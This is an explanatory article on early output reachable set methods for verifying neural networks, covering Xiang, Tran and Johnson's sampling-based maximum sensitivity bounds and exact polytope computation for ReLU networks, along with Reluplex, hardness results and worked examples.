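# Early output reachable set estimation for neural networks by Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017–2018)

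## The verification problem in 2017

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given range. Output reachable set estimation is one way to do this. It computes a region that contains every output the network can give for those inputs, then checks that the region contains no unsafe outputs. Weiming Xiang, Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor T. Johnson of Vanderbilt University published two early methods of this kind when few results on verifying networks existed.

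*Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) estimates a network's output set by running the network on sampled inputs and bounding how far the output can move when the input varies around each sample. The paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in November 2018. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, a preprint by the same three authors dated 25 December 2017, computes the output set of ReLU networks exactly. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, February 2018) covers networks that control a physical system.

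### The networks, and the limits of testing

Both 2017 papers deal with the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind of feedforward network. A vector of numbers enters at one end and passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector θ, and applies an activation function f to each entry of the result:

yₖ = fₖ(Wₖ yₖ₋₁ + θₖ), for k = 1, 2, …, L

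Here y₀ is the network's input x, and the output of layer L is the network's output y. Chaining the layers gives a single function, y = F(x). Training sets the weights and biases, which verification then treats as constants.

Without the activation functions, F would be a linear map plus a constant, and verification would be easy. Older networks mostly use smooth S-shaped curves, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Many newer ones use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, x). A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, and it passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and once we know which neurons are active, we can analyze it with ordinary linear algebra.

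Developers usually judge a network by running it on many inputs and looking at the outputs. This can expose a fault, but it cannot show that there is none. The input range contains infinitely many points, and researchers had already found that a slight change to an input can make a well-trained network give a wrong answer. Three ReLU neurons are enough to show how a fault can hide. The network

y = 20,000 · [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − 0.00005) + ReLU(x − a − 0.0001)]

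outputs zero everywhere except in a window 0.0001 wide that starts at x = a, where the output climbs to 1 and falls back. If x ranges from 0 to 1 and the window lies inside that range, 5,000 random tests miss it about 61 per cent of the time. With five inputs and a window equally narrow in each of them, the fault fills a fraction 10⁻²⁰ of the input range, and random testing is hopeless.

Xiang and colleagues encountered this problem in practice with a network that predicts the position of a two-jointed robot arm's tip. None of their 5,000 random simulations gave an unsafe position, but they still declined to call the network safe, reasoning that no finite number of simulations would be enough.

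### Reachable sets and the safety condition

Let X be the set of inputs that matter, for example all joint angles between 60 and 120 degrees. The output reachable set is the set of all outputs the network gives as its input ranges over X:

Y = { F(x) : x ∈ X }

The user also describes an unsafe region U in the space of outputs. (The papers start from the safe outputs S and write the unsafe region as "not S".) The network is safe exactly when Y and U have no point in common:

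Y ∩ U = ∅

This replaces infinitely many tests with a single question about two sets. But Y usually has an awkward shape. For a ReLU network it can have dents and corners even when X is a box, and with S-shaped activation functions its edges are curved. Xiang and colleagues therefore proposed to compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set Ỹ that contains all of Y and possibly more. "Estimation" in the title of their paper refers to this, not to statistical estimation. If Ỹ misses the unsafe region, then so does Y, because Y lies inside it. But Ỹ can overlap the unsafe region even when Y does not, as a small network shows.

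Take one input x between 0 and 2, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(1 − x), y = h₁ + h₂

For x up to 1, the output is x + (1 − x) = 1. Above 1, the neuron h₂ outputs zero and y equals x. So the exact output reachable set is the interval from 1 to 2. If we instead bound each neuron separately over the whole input range, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 3. [0, 3] is a correct over-approximation of [1, 2], but it is too wide because the calculation does not account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same x, which prevents them from both being large at once.

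| Unsafe region | Does [0, 3] touch it? | Does the exact set [1, 2] touch it? | What the over-approximation proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 4 | No | No | The network is safe |
| y ≥ 2.5 | Yes | No | Nothing |
| y ≥ 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

In both of the last two rows, the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe region, but one network is safe and the other is not. For y ≥ 1.5, a single test shows that the network is unsafe, since the input x = 1.8 gives y = 1.8. For y ≥ 2.5, no test can prove safety, so a tighter bound is needed. Splitting the input range at x = 1 and bounding each half separately gives [0, 2] and [1, 2]. Together these intervals still contain more than the exact set, but they stay below 2.5.

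A verification method can give three answers: safe, unsafe and uncertain. It is sound if its answers "safe" and "unsafe" are always correct. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches one of those two. A method that answers "safe" when [0, 3] does not overlap the unsafe region, "unsafe" when a test input produces an output in that region, and "uncertain" otherwise is sound but not complete. A method that answers "unsafe" whenever the over-approximation touches the region is not sound, because it would call the safe network in the middle row unsafe. A method that computes the exact range [1, 2] is both sound and complete. Usage varies a little. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), applies soundness only to the answer "safe" and counts a false "unsafe" as a failure of completeness.

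### Searching for a violating input: Reluplex

The best-known verification method of 2017, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, Stanford University, 2017), searches for one input that violates the requirement instead of computing the output set. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The user supplies linear constraints on the inputs and a linear description of the forbidden outputs. If the solver finds values that satisfy all of these conditions, they include an input that violates the requirement, and if it proves that no such values exist, the requirement holds.

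Most of the conditions are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, handles them well. The ReLU conditions are not linear, so Reluplex gives each ReLU neuron two variables, its value b before activation and its value f after, which must satisfy f = max(0, b). The solver starts with every variable at zero and corrects out-of-bounds variables one at a time. Along the way it allows pairs to violate the ReLU condition, for instance with b = 0 and f = 0.5, and later repairs them by changing one of the two values to match the other. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, only after it has repaired the same pair five times.

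The middle row of the table can be checked by splitting cases by hand. Since x is never negative, h₁ = x. If h₂ is active, then x is at most 1 and y = 1. If h₂ is inactive, then y = x, which is at most 2. Neither case reaches 2.5, so no violating input exists. Larger networks can have too many cases to check this way, because n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Reluplex avoids most of them by tightening the bounds on its variables during the search, which often shows that a neuron can only be active or only inactive. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, the rest often needed no splitting.

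Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that became a standard test case. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in all, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice (no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient for networks whose inputs vary continuously.

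They first set Reluplex against general-purpose solvers on eight easy questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Two of the four SMT solvers answered none and the other two answered two each, while Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Then came ten realistic requirements:

- If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "no conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. The proofs took about four and a half days of computing in total.
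- If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "no conflict". The two requirements of this form held on all 42 networks tested.
- With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network says either "no conflict" or "weak left" again. Reluplex found an input that breaks this rule, and so confirmed a discrepancy that had also turned up in simulations.

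The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete in theory, but its implementation uses rounded numbers for speed. The program checks and corrects the accumulated error, though Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee soundness. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the algorithm to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

### Sigmoid networks and robustness around a point

Reluplex works only for ReLU. For networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) activation functions, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella proposed in 2010 to replace each curve with a chain of straight segments and pass the result to an existing SMT solver. If the solver returns an input that violates the property in this approximation but not in the real network, the method refines the segments and tries again. It handled networks of at most 20 hidden neurons.

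Other groups studied a narrower property called local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer everywhere in a small neighbourhood of one chosen input. Osbert Bastani and colleagues made the neighbourhood so small that no ReLU neuron switches inside it, which makes the problem linear. Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues replaced the neighbourhood with a finite set of points and checked those layer by layer. Their method works for any activation function, but the proof depends on the assumption that the chosen points represent the inputs between them.

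Reluplex can also answer such questions, but larger neighbourhoods can take it much longer. At one ACAS Xu input, it took six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 per coordinate alters the advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

Xiang and colleagues distinguished their research from the work above by seeking guarantees that covered a whole region of inputs and held for nearly any activation function. They required only that the function never decrease as its input grows.

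### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for the slow progress. They stated that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. This means that a "yes" answer can be checked quickly with the right hint, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves all cases in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

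The hardness argument translates logic puzzles into neural networks. Solving a 3-SAT problem means assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause, such as "p or q or not r", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron can evaluate a clause. With s = 1 − r, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − s) equals 1 if at least one part of the example clause is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values for all the clauses, and any input that makes the total equal the number of clauses solves the puzzle.

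Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found mistakes in both halves of the proof, though they did not doubt the result. A network accepts any real number, so the construction needs a part that restricts each input to values close to 0 or 1. The part in the original proof fails to do this because every number between 0 and 1 passes its test. Sälzer and Lange replace it with |x − ½| − ½, which two ReLU neurons can compute and which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The other half, on checking a "yes" quickly, used a violating input as the hint but did not rule out that the input might need an enormous number of digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which neurons are active, which reduces the check to a linear program solvable in polynomial time.

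This repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). Restricting verification to simple-looking networks is therefore unlikely to make it easier.

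NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out quick answers on particular networks, and the ACAS Xu results contain many. But a method that is both sound and complete should be expected to run out of time on some inputs, as Reluplex did, while a method that must always finish quickly will sometimes have to return "uncertain". Of the two Vanderbilt methods of 2017, one takes the first approach and the other takes the second.

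### Three authors from control theory

Xiang, Tran and Johnson came to neural networks from research on cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes controlled by computers, and hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, like a car changing gear. According to the biographies printed with *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang received a doctorate from Southwest Jiaotong University in Chengdu in 2014 with a thesis on formal methods for hybrid traffic systems, and was a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt from 2016 to 2019. Tran was a doctoral student there, working on hybrid and switching systems and on distributed control. Johnson, who had received a doctorate from the University of Illinois in 2013, developed software tools to make cyber-physical systems more reliable.

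Engineers in that field routinely compute sets. They rarely know the exact starting state of a vehicle, so they start from a set of possible states, work out where that set can go, and check that it never meets an unsafe region. In 2017 Xiang, Tran and Johnson published a paper on output reachable set estimation for switched linear systems, which follow one linear rule at a time and switch between rules. The same approach can be applied to a layered network by treating layers as time steps.

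Other researchers had already bounded the reachable sets of recurrent networks, whose state evolves according to differential equations. They used Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that limit how far a system can stray. An MLP is a chain of algebraic formulas with no evolving state, so Xiang and colleagues judged Lyapunov functions unsuitable for it. They instead borrowed from verification tools that run a finite number of simulations and put a guaranteed margin around each, and they introduced a quantity called maximum sensitivity to supply the margin.

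Computing a set of outputs, rather than a yes-or-no answer, also had a practical use. When a network controls a vehicle, its output is the vehicle's next command, so the analysis has to follow the effects of every possible command. Xiang et al. later did this for an adaptive cruise control system. They computed the set of accelerations the network could order, passed it to a separate program that bounds the cars' motion until the next command, and repeated the cycle. In this way they proved that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front begins to brake.

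## Bounding outputs by sampling and maximum sensitivity, 2017–2018

The method that Xiang, Tran and Johnson posted in August 2017 puts a guaranteed margin around each of a finite number of test runs. If the neighbourhoods of the tested inputs together cover the whole input set, these runs account for every input. The method has four steps:

1. Cover the input set X with cells of radius δ. The cell centred at xᵢ contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of xᵢ by at most δ, so it is a box with sides of length 2δ.
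2. Run the network at each centre to get an output yᵢ.
3. Bound how far any coordinate of the output can move from yᵢ while the input stays in the cell. Call this bound εᵢ.
4. Draw a box of radius εᵢ around yᵢ, and take the union of all the boxes.

Every input in X lies in some cell, so the union contains every output and is an over-approximation. Cells at the edge of X may extend beyond it, which can make the union larger than necessary.

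### Maximum sensitivity, layer by layer

The third step relies on maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the most affected output coordinate when each input coordinate moves by at most δ:

ε(x, δ) = max ‖F(x + Δx) − F(x)‖, over all Δx with ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ

Here ‖·‖ is the infinity norm, the largest absolute value among a vector's entries. Earlier researchers had defined a network's sensitivity as an average change, which helped them choose weights and architectures. Xiang and colleagues needed the worst case, because an average does not bound the change for any one input.

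Finding this maximum for a whole network at once is hard, so they work through the layers in order. Suppose the input to a layer is v at the centre of the cell, and each entry of v can move by at most r. For the first layer, v = x and r = δ. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Neuron i has the weighted sum zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ + θᵢ. This sum can move by at most sᵢ = r · Σⱼ|wᵢⱼ|, and it moves that far when every entry of v shifts by the full r in the direction that helps.
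2. The activation function f never decreases, so its smallest and largest values between zᵢ − sᵢ and zᵢ + sᵢ are at the two ends. The neuron's output therefore changes by at most γᵢ, the larger of f(zᵢ + sᵢ) − f(zᵢ) and f(zᵢ) − f(zᵢ − sᵢ).
3. The largest γᵢ in the layer becomes the radius r for the next layer.

The radius after the last layer is the bound ε. Xiang and colleagues write these steps as a chain of small optimisation problems, but the formulas above solve them directly. Only the second step uses the activation function, evaluating it at most two extra times per neuron. The same procedure therefore works for ReLU, the logistic function and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

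### One cell worked by hand

Their first example is a network with two inputs, five hidden tanh neurons and two outputs, with randomly generated weights. The output layer has no activation function. Both inputs range from 0 to 1, so cells of radius 0.1 divide the input set into 25 squares. For the cell centred at (0.1, 0.1), the hidden layer works out like this:

| Hidden neuron | Input weights | Weighted sum at centre | Sum moves by at most | Output at centre | Largest change in output |
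|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9507, −0.7680 | 1.012 | 0.172 | 0.766 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.9707, 0.0270 | −0.809 | 0.100 | −0.669 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.6876, −0.0626 | −0.421 | 0.075 | −0.398 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.4301, 0.1724 | 0.323 | 0.060 | 0.312 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.7408, −0.7948 | −0.682 | 0.154 | −0.593 | 0.109 |

Neuron 5's sum can move by 0.1 × (0.7408 + 0.7948) = 0.154, so it stays between −0.836 and −0.529. Applying tanh to these two ends gives −0.684 and −0.484. The second is further from the central value of −0.593, differing from it by 0.109. No other neuron can change by as much, so 0.109 is the radius for the output layer.

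The absolute values of the weights into the two outputs add up to 4.344 and 4.463. Multiplying each sum by the radius gives 0.472 and 0.485, and the method keeps the larger. The network's output at the centre is (−2.69, 1.40), so the output box is a square of side 0.97 around that point.

The actual outputs cover a much smaller area than the computed bound allows. Linearising the network at the cell's centre, or replacing it with its best straight-line approximation there, predicts a range of about 0.29 by 0.48. Running the network at the cell's four corners gives a range of the same size, with the first output running from −2.82 to −2.53 and the second from 1.15 to 1.63. The largest change from the centre is about 0.26, little more than half of the computed 0.485.

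Xiang and colleagues equate the result of their recursion with the maximum sensitivity. This is correct for a single layer, but for several layers the result is only an upper bound. Their safety guarantee still holds, because an overestimate only makes the boxes larger.

The bound is loose for two reasons. First, the calculation uses a single radius for every neuron in a layer. Neuron 4 can change by at most 0.055, but the calculation for the output layer uses 0.109. Second, the calculation ignores the neurons' dependence on the same inputs. Neurons 3 and 5 both have positive weights in the first output, so the upper bound on that output is calculated with both at their highest, even though neuron 3 is highest when the first input is 0 and neuron 5 when it is 0.2. The same effect widened [1, 2] to [0, 3] in the two-neuron network above.

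### SAFE, UNSAFE or UNCERTAIN

To verify a safety requirement, the algorithm first runs the network at the cell centres and returns UNSAFE if a centre in X gives an unsafe output. Otherwise it computes the boxes and returns SAFE if none touches the unsafe region, or UNCERTAIN if any does. The method is therefore sound but not complete at any fixed radius.

If the result is UNCERTAIN, the user can try again with smaller cells. In the recursion, each layer multiplies the radius by at most the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for both tanh and ReLU) times the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron. In the example, these sums are 1.72 for the hidden layer and 4.46 for the output layer, so ε cannot exceed 7.7δ. Halving δ halves this limit, and if the network is safe by some margin, the method can prove it with small enough cells. But each additional layer adds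 another factor to the limit, which can become very large in a deep network.

Xiang and colleagues ran the example with four radii:

| Radius δ | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.044 s |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.053 s |
| 0.025 | 400 | 0.086 s |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.251 s |

Smaller cells gave a visibly tighter estimate, and the estimate computed with 25 cells contained all 10,000 random outputs. They then tested the same network for safety. The first input now ranged from −1 to 2 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6, and the first output had to stay between −3.7 and −1.5. The method returned UNCERTAIN with 15 cells of radius 0.1 and SAFE with 60 cells of radius 0.05.

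### The robot arm

Their main application was the two-jointed robot arm mentioned earlier. The network that predicts the position (x, y) of its tip from the two joint angles is the same size as the one in the first example. The training data came only from the arm's normal working zone, where both angles lie between 75 and 105 degrees. The arm may occasionally stray into a buffer zone around this, down to 60 or up to 120 degrees. The predicted position had to stay within −14 ≤ x ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 17 over both zones. Three quarters of the combined range of joint angles contained no training data, so it was sensible to check for unexpected outputs there.

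With δ = 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), the estimated output set extended beyond the safe region, so the answer was UNCERTAIN. With δ = 0.02, the whole estimate fitted inside the safe region, which proved the network safe. The 5,000 random runs were all safe too, but they could not prove that the network was. Covering the range takes at least 121 cells at the larger radius and 729 at the smaller, so the proof needed far fewer runs of the network than the random test.

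The proof covers only the network's predictions. The arm's real tip could be somewhere other than predicted, and ruling that out would require a separate check of the network's accuracy. All of these networks also had only five hidden neurons, so the experiments show that the method works on tiny networks but not that it scales to larger ones.

### A separate interval for each neuron

In February 2018 the group published a refinement that removes the first cause of looseness. Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models*, drop the shared radius and keep a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. If the j-th input to a layer lies between aⱼ and bⱼ, then the output of neuron i lies between

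f(Σⱼ min(wᵢⱼaⱼ, wᵢⱼbⱼ) + θᵢ) and f(Σⱼ max(wᵢⱼaⱼ, wᵢⱼbⱼ) + θᵢ)

The lower bound uses the smallest input value for each positive weight and the largest for each negative weight, and the upper bound does the reverse. The resulting intervals become the inputs to the next layer. This is ordinary interval arithmetic, and it takes about as much computation as the recursion with a single radius.

In the cell worked above, neuron 4 now has the interval from 0.257 to 0.365, where the shared radius would have allowed anything from 0.203 to 0.421. Liu and colleagues describe an intermediate version as well, which gives each neuron its own radius but keeps the interval centred on the neuron's output at the middle of the cell. Applied to the same cell, the three versions give these output boxes:

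| What each layer passes to the next | Size of the output box |
|---|---|
| One radius for all neurons (August 2017) | 0.97 × 0.97 |
| One radius per neuron | 0.73 × 0.79 |
| One interval per neuron (February 2018) | 0.68 × 0.72 |
| Range the outputs really fill | 0.29 × 0.48 |

Most of the gain comes from treating the neurons separately. Dropping the shared centre adds a little more because tanh flattens towards its ends, which lets a neuron's output move further in one direction than in the other. The remaining gap exists because intervals cannot represent the dependence between neurons.

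The same paper applies the method to networks that predict a physical system's next state from its current state and a control input. To follow the system for many steps, the algorithm uses each estimated set of states as the next input set. Any excess in one estimate carries into the next, so tight bounds matter even more than for a single run.

The main example is a magnet floating above an electromagnet. A network with eight hidden neurons predicts the magnet's height from its previous height and the current in the coil. The height started anywhere between 4 and 5 millimetres, and the current could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1 amperes at each step. Computing the estimate took 0.049 seconds with each of the two inputs divided into five parts, and 0.474 seconds with each divided into 20. Late in the run, between steps 40 and 50, the lower limit on the height kept falling towards 0.6 with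 the coarse division but held at about 0.7 with the fine one. All 200 random trajectories stayed within both estimates. The researchers did not test a safety requirement on the magnet, so the example demonstrates the bounds but does not prove safety.

### How the number of cells grows

Liu and colleagues point out a useful property of the method: the number of boxes stays the same from the first layer to the last. Each cell produces exactly one output box, and different processors can work on different cells at the same time. The cost lies in the number of cells at the start. Covering a cube of side 1 in n dimensions takes

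⌈1/(2δ)⌉ⁿ

cells, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. (Xiang and colleagues give this formula for the box where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, but that box has side 2. The formula fits their own example, where 25 cells cover a square of side 1.)

At δ = 0.05, this comes to 100 cells for two inputs and 100,000 for five, the number of inputs in an ACAS Xu network. Halving the radius raises the counts to 400 and 3.2 million. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image, with one input per pixel, would require 10⁷⁸⁴ cells at δ = 0.05.

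Depth makes this worse. Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues acknowledged that the error builds up at each layer, so a deep network needs a much finer division of the input set to avoid a very loose estimate. The method therefore suits networks with few inputs and few layers. Many controllers have few inputs, and later research on them continued to divide the input set. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) recommends this particularly for input sets that are large but low-dimensional.

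### Dividing only where it helps

A uniform grid spends as much effort on cells that make no difference to the answer as on those that decide it. Xiang et al. addressed this in their paper on neural network control systems, which appeared online in 2020 and in print in May 2021. Their simulation-guided method uses random runs of the network to decide which cells to divide:

1. Run the network on a number of sample inputs and find the smallest box that contains all the resulting outputs.
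2. Treat the whole input set as one cell and bound its outputs with interval arithmetic.
3. If a cell's output box lies inside the sample box, leave that cell alone. Otherwise cut it in half and bound each half.
4. Repeat until no cell is left to divide or the cells reach a chosen minimum width.

The third step is safe because the network has already produced outputs on every side of the sample box. Any box that encloses all the outputs must therefore contain the sample box, so a cell whose outputs stay within the sample box cannot make the final answer larger. The random runs only determine where the method concentrates its computation, and the guarantee still comes from the interval bounds, which cover every cell.

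On the robot arm, with 1,000 sample runs and a minimum width of 0.01, the method needed 397 cells and 0.14 seconds, compared with 16,384 cells and 4.4 seconds for a uniform grid of the same precision. Both gave the same range, with x between −12.03 and 1.12 and y between 2.84 and 14.89, well inside the safe region. The saving of about 97 per cent applies to computing this range tightly. Proving the arm safe was easier, and cells four times as wide had been enough for that in 2017.

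The method also relies on one enclosing box describing the outputs well enough. It does for the arm, because the safe region is also a box. If an unsafe region lay inside the sample box, in a gap between outputs, the undivided cells could have output boxes too coarse to show that no outputs fall in it.

Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, called this the state of the art in dividing input sets and then improved on it. The original algorithm divides the next cell on a stack, whether or not that cell makes the estimate too large. Theirs divides the cell whose output box extends furthest beyond the sampled outputs, and it can aim for tighter shapes than a box. On the robot arm, with two seconds of computing time, these changes cut the excess area of the estimate by 80 per cent. Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN, a method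 that encloses each activation function between two straight lines, raised the reduction to 96 per cent. Their tests on larger networks varied no more than four inputs at once, and they left higher-dimensional input sets to future research.

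## Exact output sets for ReLU networks, and how both methods scaled

Estimates built from cells include some excess because the edges of the cells don't depend on the network. In their December 2017 preprint, Xiang and colleagues instead divided the input set along the boundaries where ReLU neurons switch on or off. Within each piece the network is linear, so the method can compute its outputs exactly.

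### Splitting a layer by activation pattern

The method works with polytopes, which are bounded regions described by finitely many linear inequalities, such as polygons in two dimensions. An activation pattern records which neurons in a layer are active and which are inactive. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns. Given an input polytope X, the method does the following for each pattern h:

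1. Keep the part of X that produces the pattern. A neuron is active when its weighted sum is positive, which is a linear inequality, so this part is also a polytope.
2. Apply the layer's linear map, Wx + θ.
3. Set the coordinates of the inactive neurons to zero.

In symbols, let Pₕ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

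Xₕ = { x ∈ X : Pₕ(Wx + θ) ≥ 0 and (I − Pₕ)(Wx + θ) ≤ 0 }

Yₕ = { Pₕ(Wx + θ) : x ∈ Xₕ }

The layer's output set is the union of all the Yₕ. Every input in X has some pattern, so the union includes every output, and it includes only outputs because each of its points comes from an input in X. Each polytope in the union becomes an input polytope for the next layer. An output layer without an activation function needs only the second step.

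The exact method gives a tighter output range for the two-neuron network from the first section. For x between 0 and 1, both neurons are active, and the pair (h₁, h₂) moves along the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), where the sum is always 1. For x between 1 and 2, only h₁ is active, and the pair moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The exact output set is therefore [1, 2], whereas bounding the neurons separately gave [0, 3].

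To check safety, the algorithm combines the inequalities of each output polytope with those of the unsafe region and uses a linear program to test whether any point satisfies them all. If such a point exists for at least one polytope, the algorithm returns UNSAFE. Otherwise, it returns SAFE. Because the output set is exact, the method is sound and complete.

### A triangle worked by hand

Take a layer of two neurons with identity weights and zero bias, which simply replaces negative coordinates with zero. Let the input set be the triangle with corners (−1, 2), (2, −1) and (−1, −1). The four patterns divide it as follows:

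| Active neurons | Corners of this part of the triangle | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | The same small triangle |
| First only | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, −1), (0, −1) | The segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| Second only | (0, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 2), (−1, 0) | The segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
| Neither | (0, 0), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) | The point (0, 0) |

The output set is a small triangle with a spike along each axis. It is not convex, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) belong to it but their midpoint, (1, 1), does not. No single polytope can describe such a set exactly, so the method has to work with unions of polytopes.

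The example also reveals an error in equation 12 of the preprint, which gives y = x for patterns with both active and inactive neurons. Xiang and colleagues first derive y = Pₕx, which sets the inactive neurons' outputs to zero, and their drawing correctly shows the results as lines on the axes. The error in equation 12 carries over into Theorems 2 and 3 and the pseudocode.

With the printed formula, the second row of the table would give the four-sided region instead of a segment. That region contains (1, −0.5), which no ReLU layer can output, and leaves out (1.8, 0), which the input (1.8, −0.8) produces. The printed formula would therefore give a false SAFE if the unsafe region were a small square around (1.8, 0), and a false UNSAFE if it were a small square around (1, −0.5). Theorem 3 also has the wrong sign on one bias term, but the pseudocode has the correct sign.

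The slip affects the write-up, not the idea. Liu and colleagues give the formula with the zeroing step in their survey. The original software probably included that step too, since all 8,000 sampled outputs in the preprint's experiment lay inside the computed set.

### An experiment with 49 neurons

The test network had three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven ReLU neurons each, and two outputs, with random weights and biases. Each input ranged from −1 to 1. There were 20 polytopes after the first layer and 1,250 after the last. If every activation pattern had occurred for every polytope in every layer, the output set would have consisted of 2⁴⁹ polytopes, or about 560 trillion.

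The computation took 1,238 seconds on a personal computer. Different patterns and polytopes do not depend on each other, so a program can process them in parallel. Xiang and colleagues report that using four cores cut the time to 705 seconds, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

They then checked the network against two unsafe regions, both squares of side 2. It was safe for the square centred at (0, 0) and unsafe for the one centred at (0, 5).

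### Why most patterns are empty

Each neuron in the first layer switches along a flat boundary: a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three. Three lines can divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns of three neurons never occurs. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use the general formula, which Thomas Zaslavsky proved in 1975. With d inputs, n neurons produce at most

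C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

patterns, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For seven neurons and three inputs this gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64, half of the 128 possible patterns. The experiment produced only 20 because some of these regions lie outside the input cube.

The limit applies in deeper layers too. A linear map cannot add dimensions, so a polytope that starts with three dimensions never has more than three, however wide the layers are. Zeroing can also remove dimensions permanently, as when it flattened parts of the triangle into segments and a point. Seven neurons can cut a segment into at most eight pieces, and they cannot divide a point.

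These limits still allow 64⁷ polytopes in the experiment, or about 4 trillion, so they do not explain why there were only 1,250. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average instead of the maximum. They estimate that a network with random weights has about

(number of neurons)^(number of inputs) / (number of inputs)!

non-empty patterns over its whole input space, regardless of its depth. Reaching the maximum would require a typical neuron to switch on and off many times across the input space, which random weights rarely cause. Training did not change this much. On networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, Hanin and Rolnick counted the patterns along two-dimensional slices of the input space, and the counts stayed close to their starting values. Networks near the maximum are also fragile: according to *Complexity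 of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), a small random change to their weights removes most of the regions.

For 49 neurons and three inputs, the estimate is about 20,000 patterns over the whole input space, which is compatible with 1,250 in one cube. But the number of inputs is an exponent in the estimate, so an ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons and five inputs, would have about 20 billion. At the experiment's rate of about one polytope per second, computing them all would take more than 600 years, though a safety requirement usually concerns only part of the input space, which reduces the number. Image networks can have more inputs than neurons, and then Hanin and Rolnick's bound grows as 2 to the power of the number of neurons, as fast as the number of possible patterns.

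Xiang and colleagues named deeper networks as a goal for future research and wrote that the key would be to describe each hidden layer's output with "as few polyhedra as possible".

### Sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant

Liu and colleagues gave the two Vanderbilt methods the names other researchers use, ExactReach for the polytope method and MaxSens for the cell method. They also remark that a function's sensitivity is "equivalent to the Lipschitz constant of the function", which is the smallest number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input.

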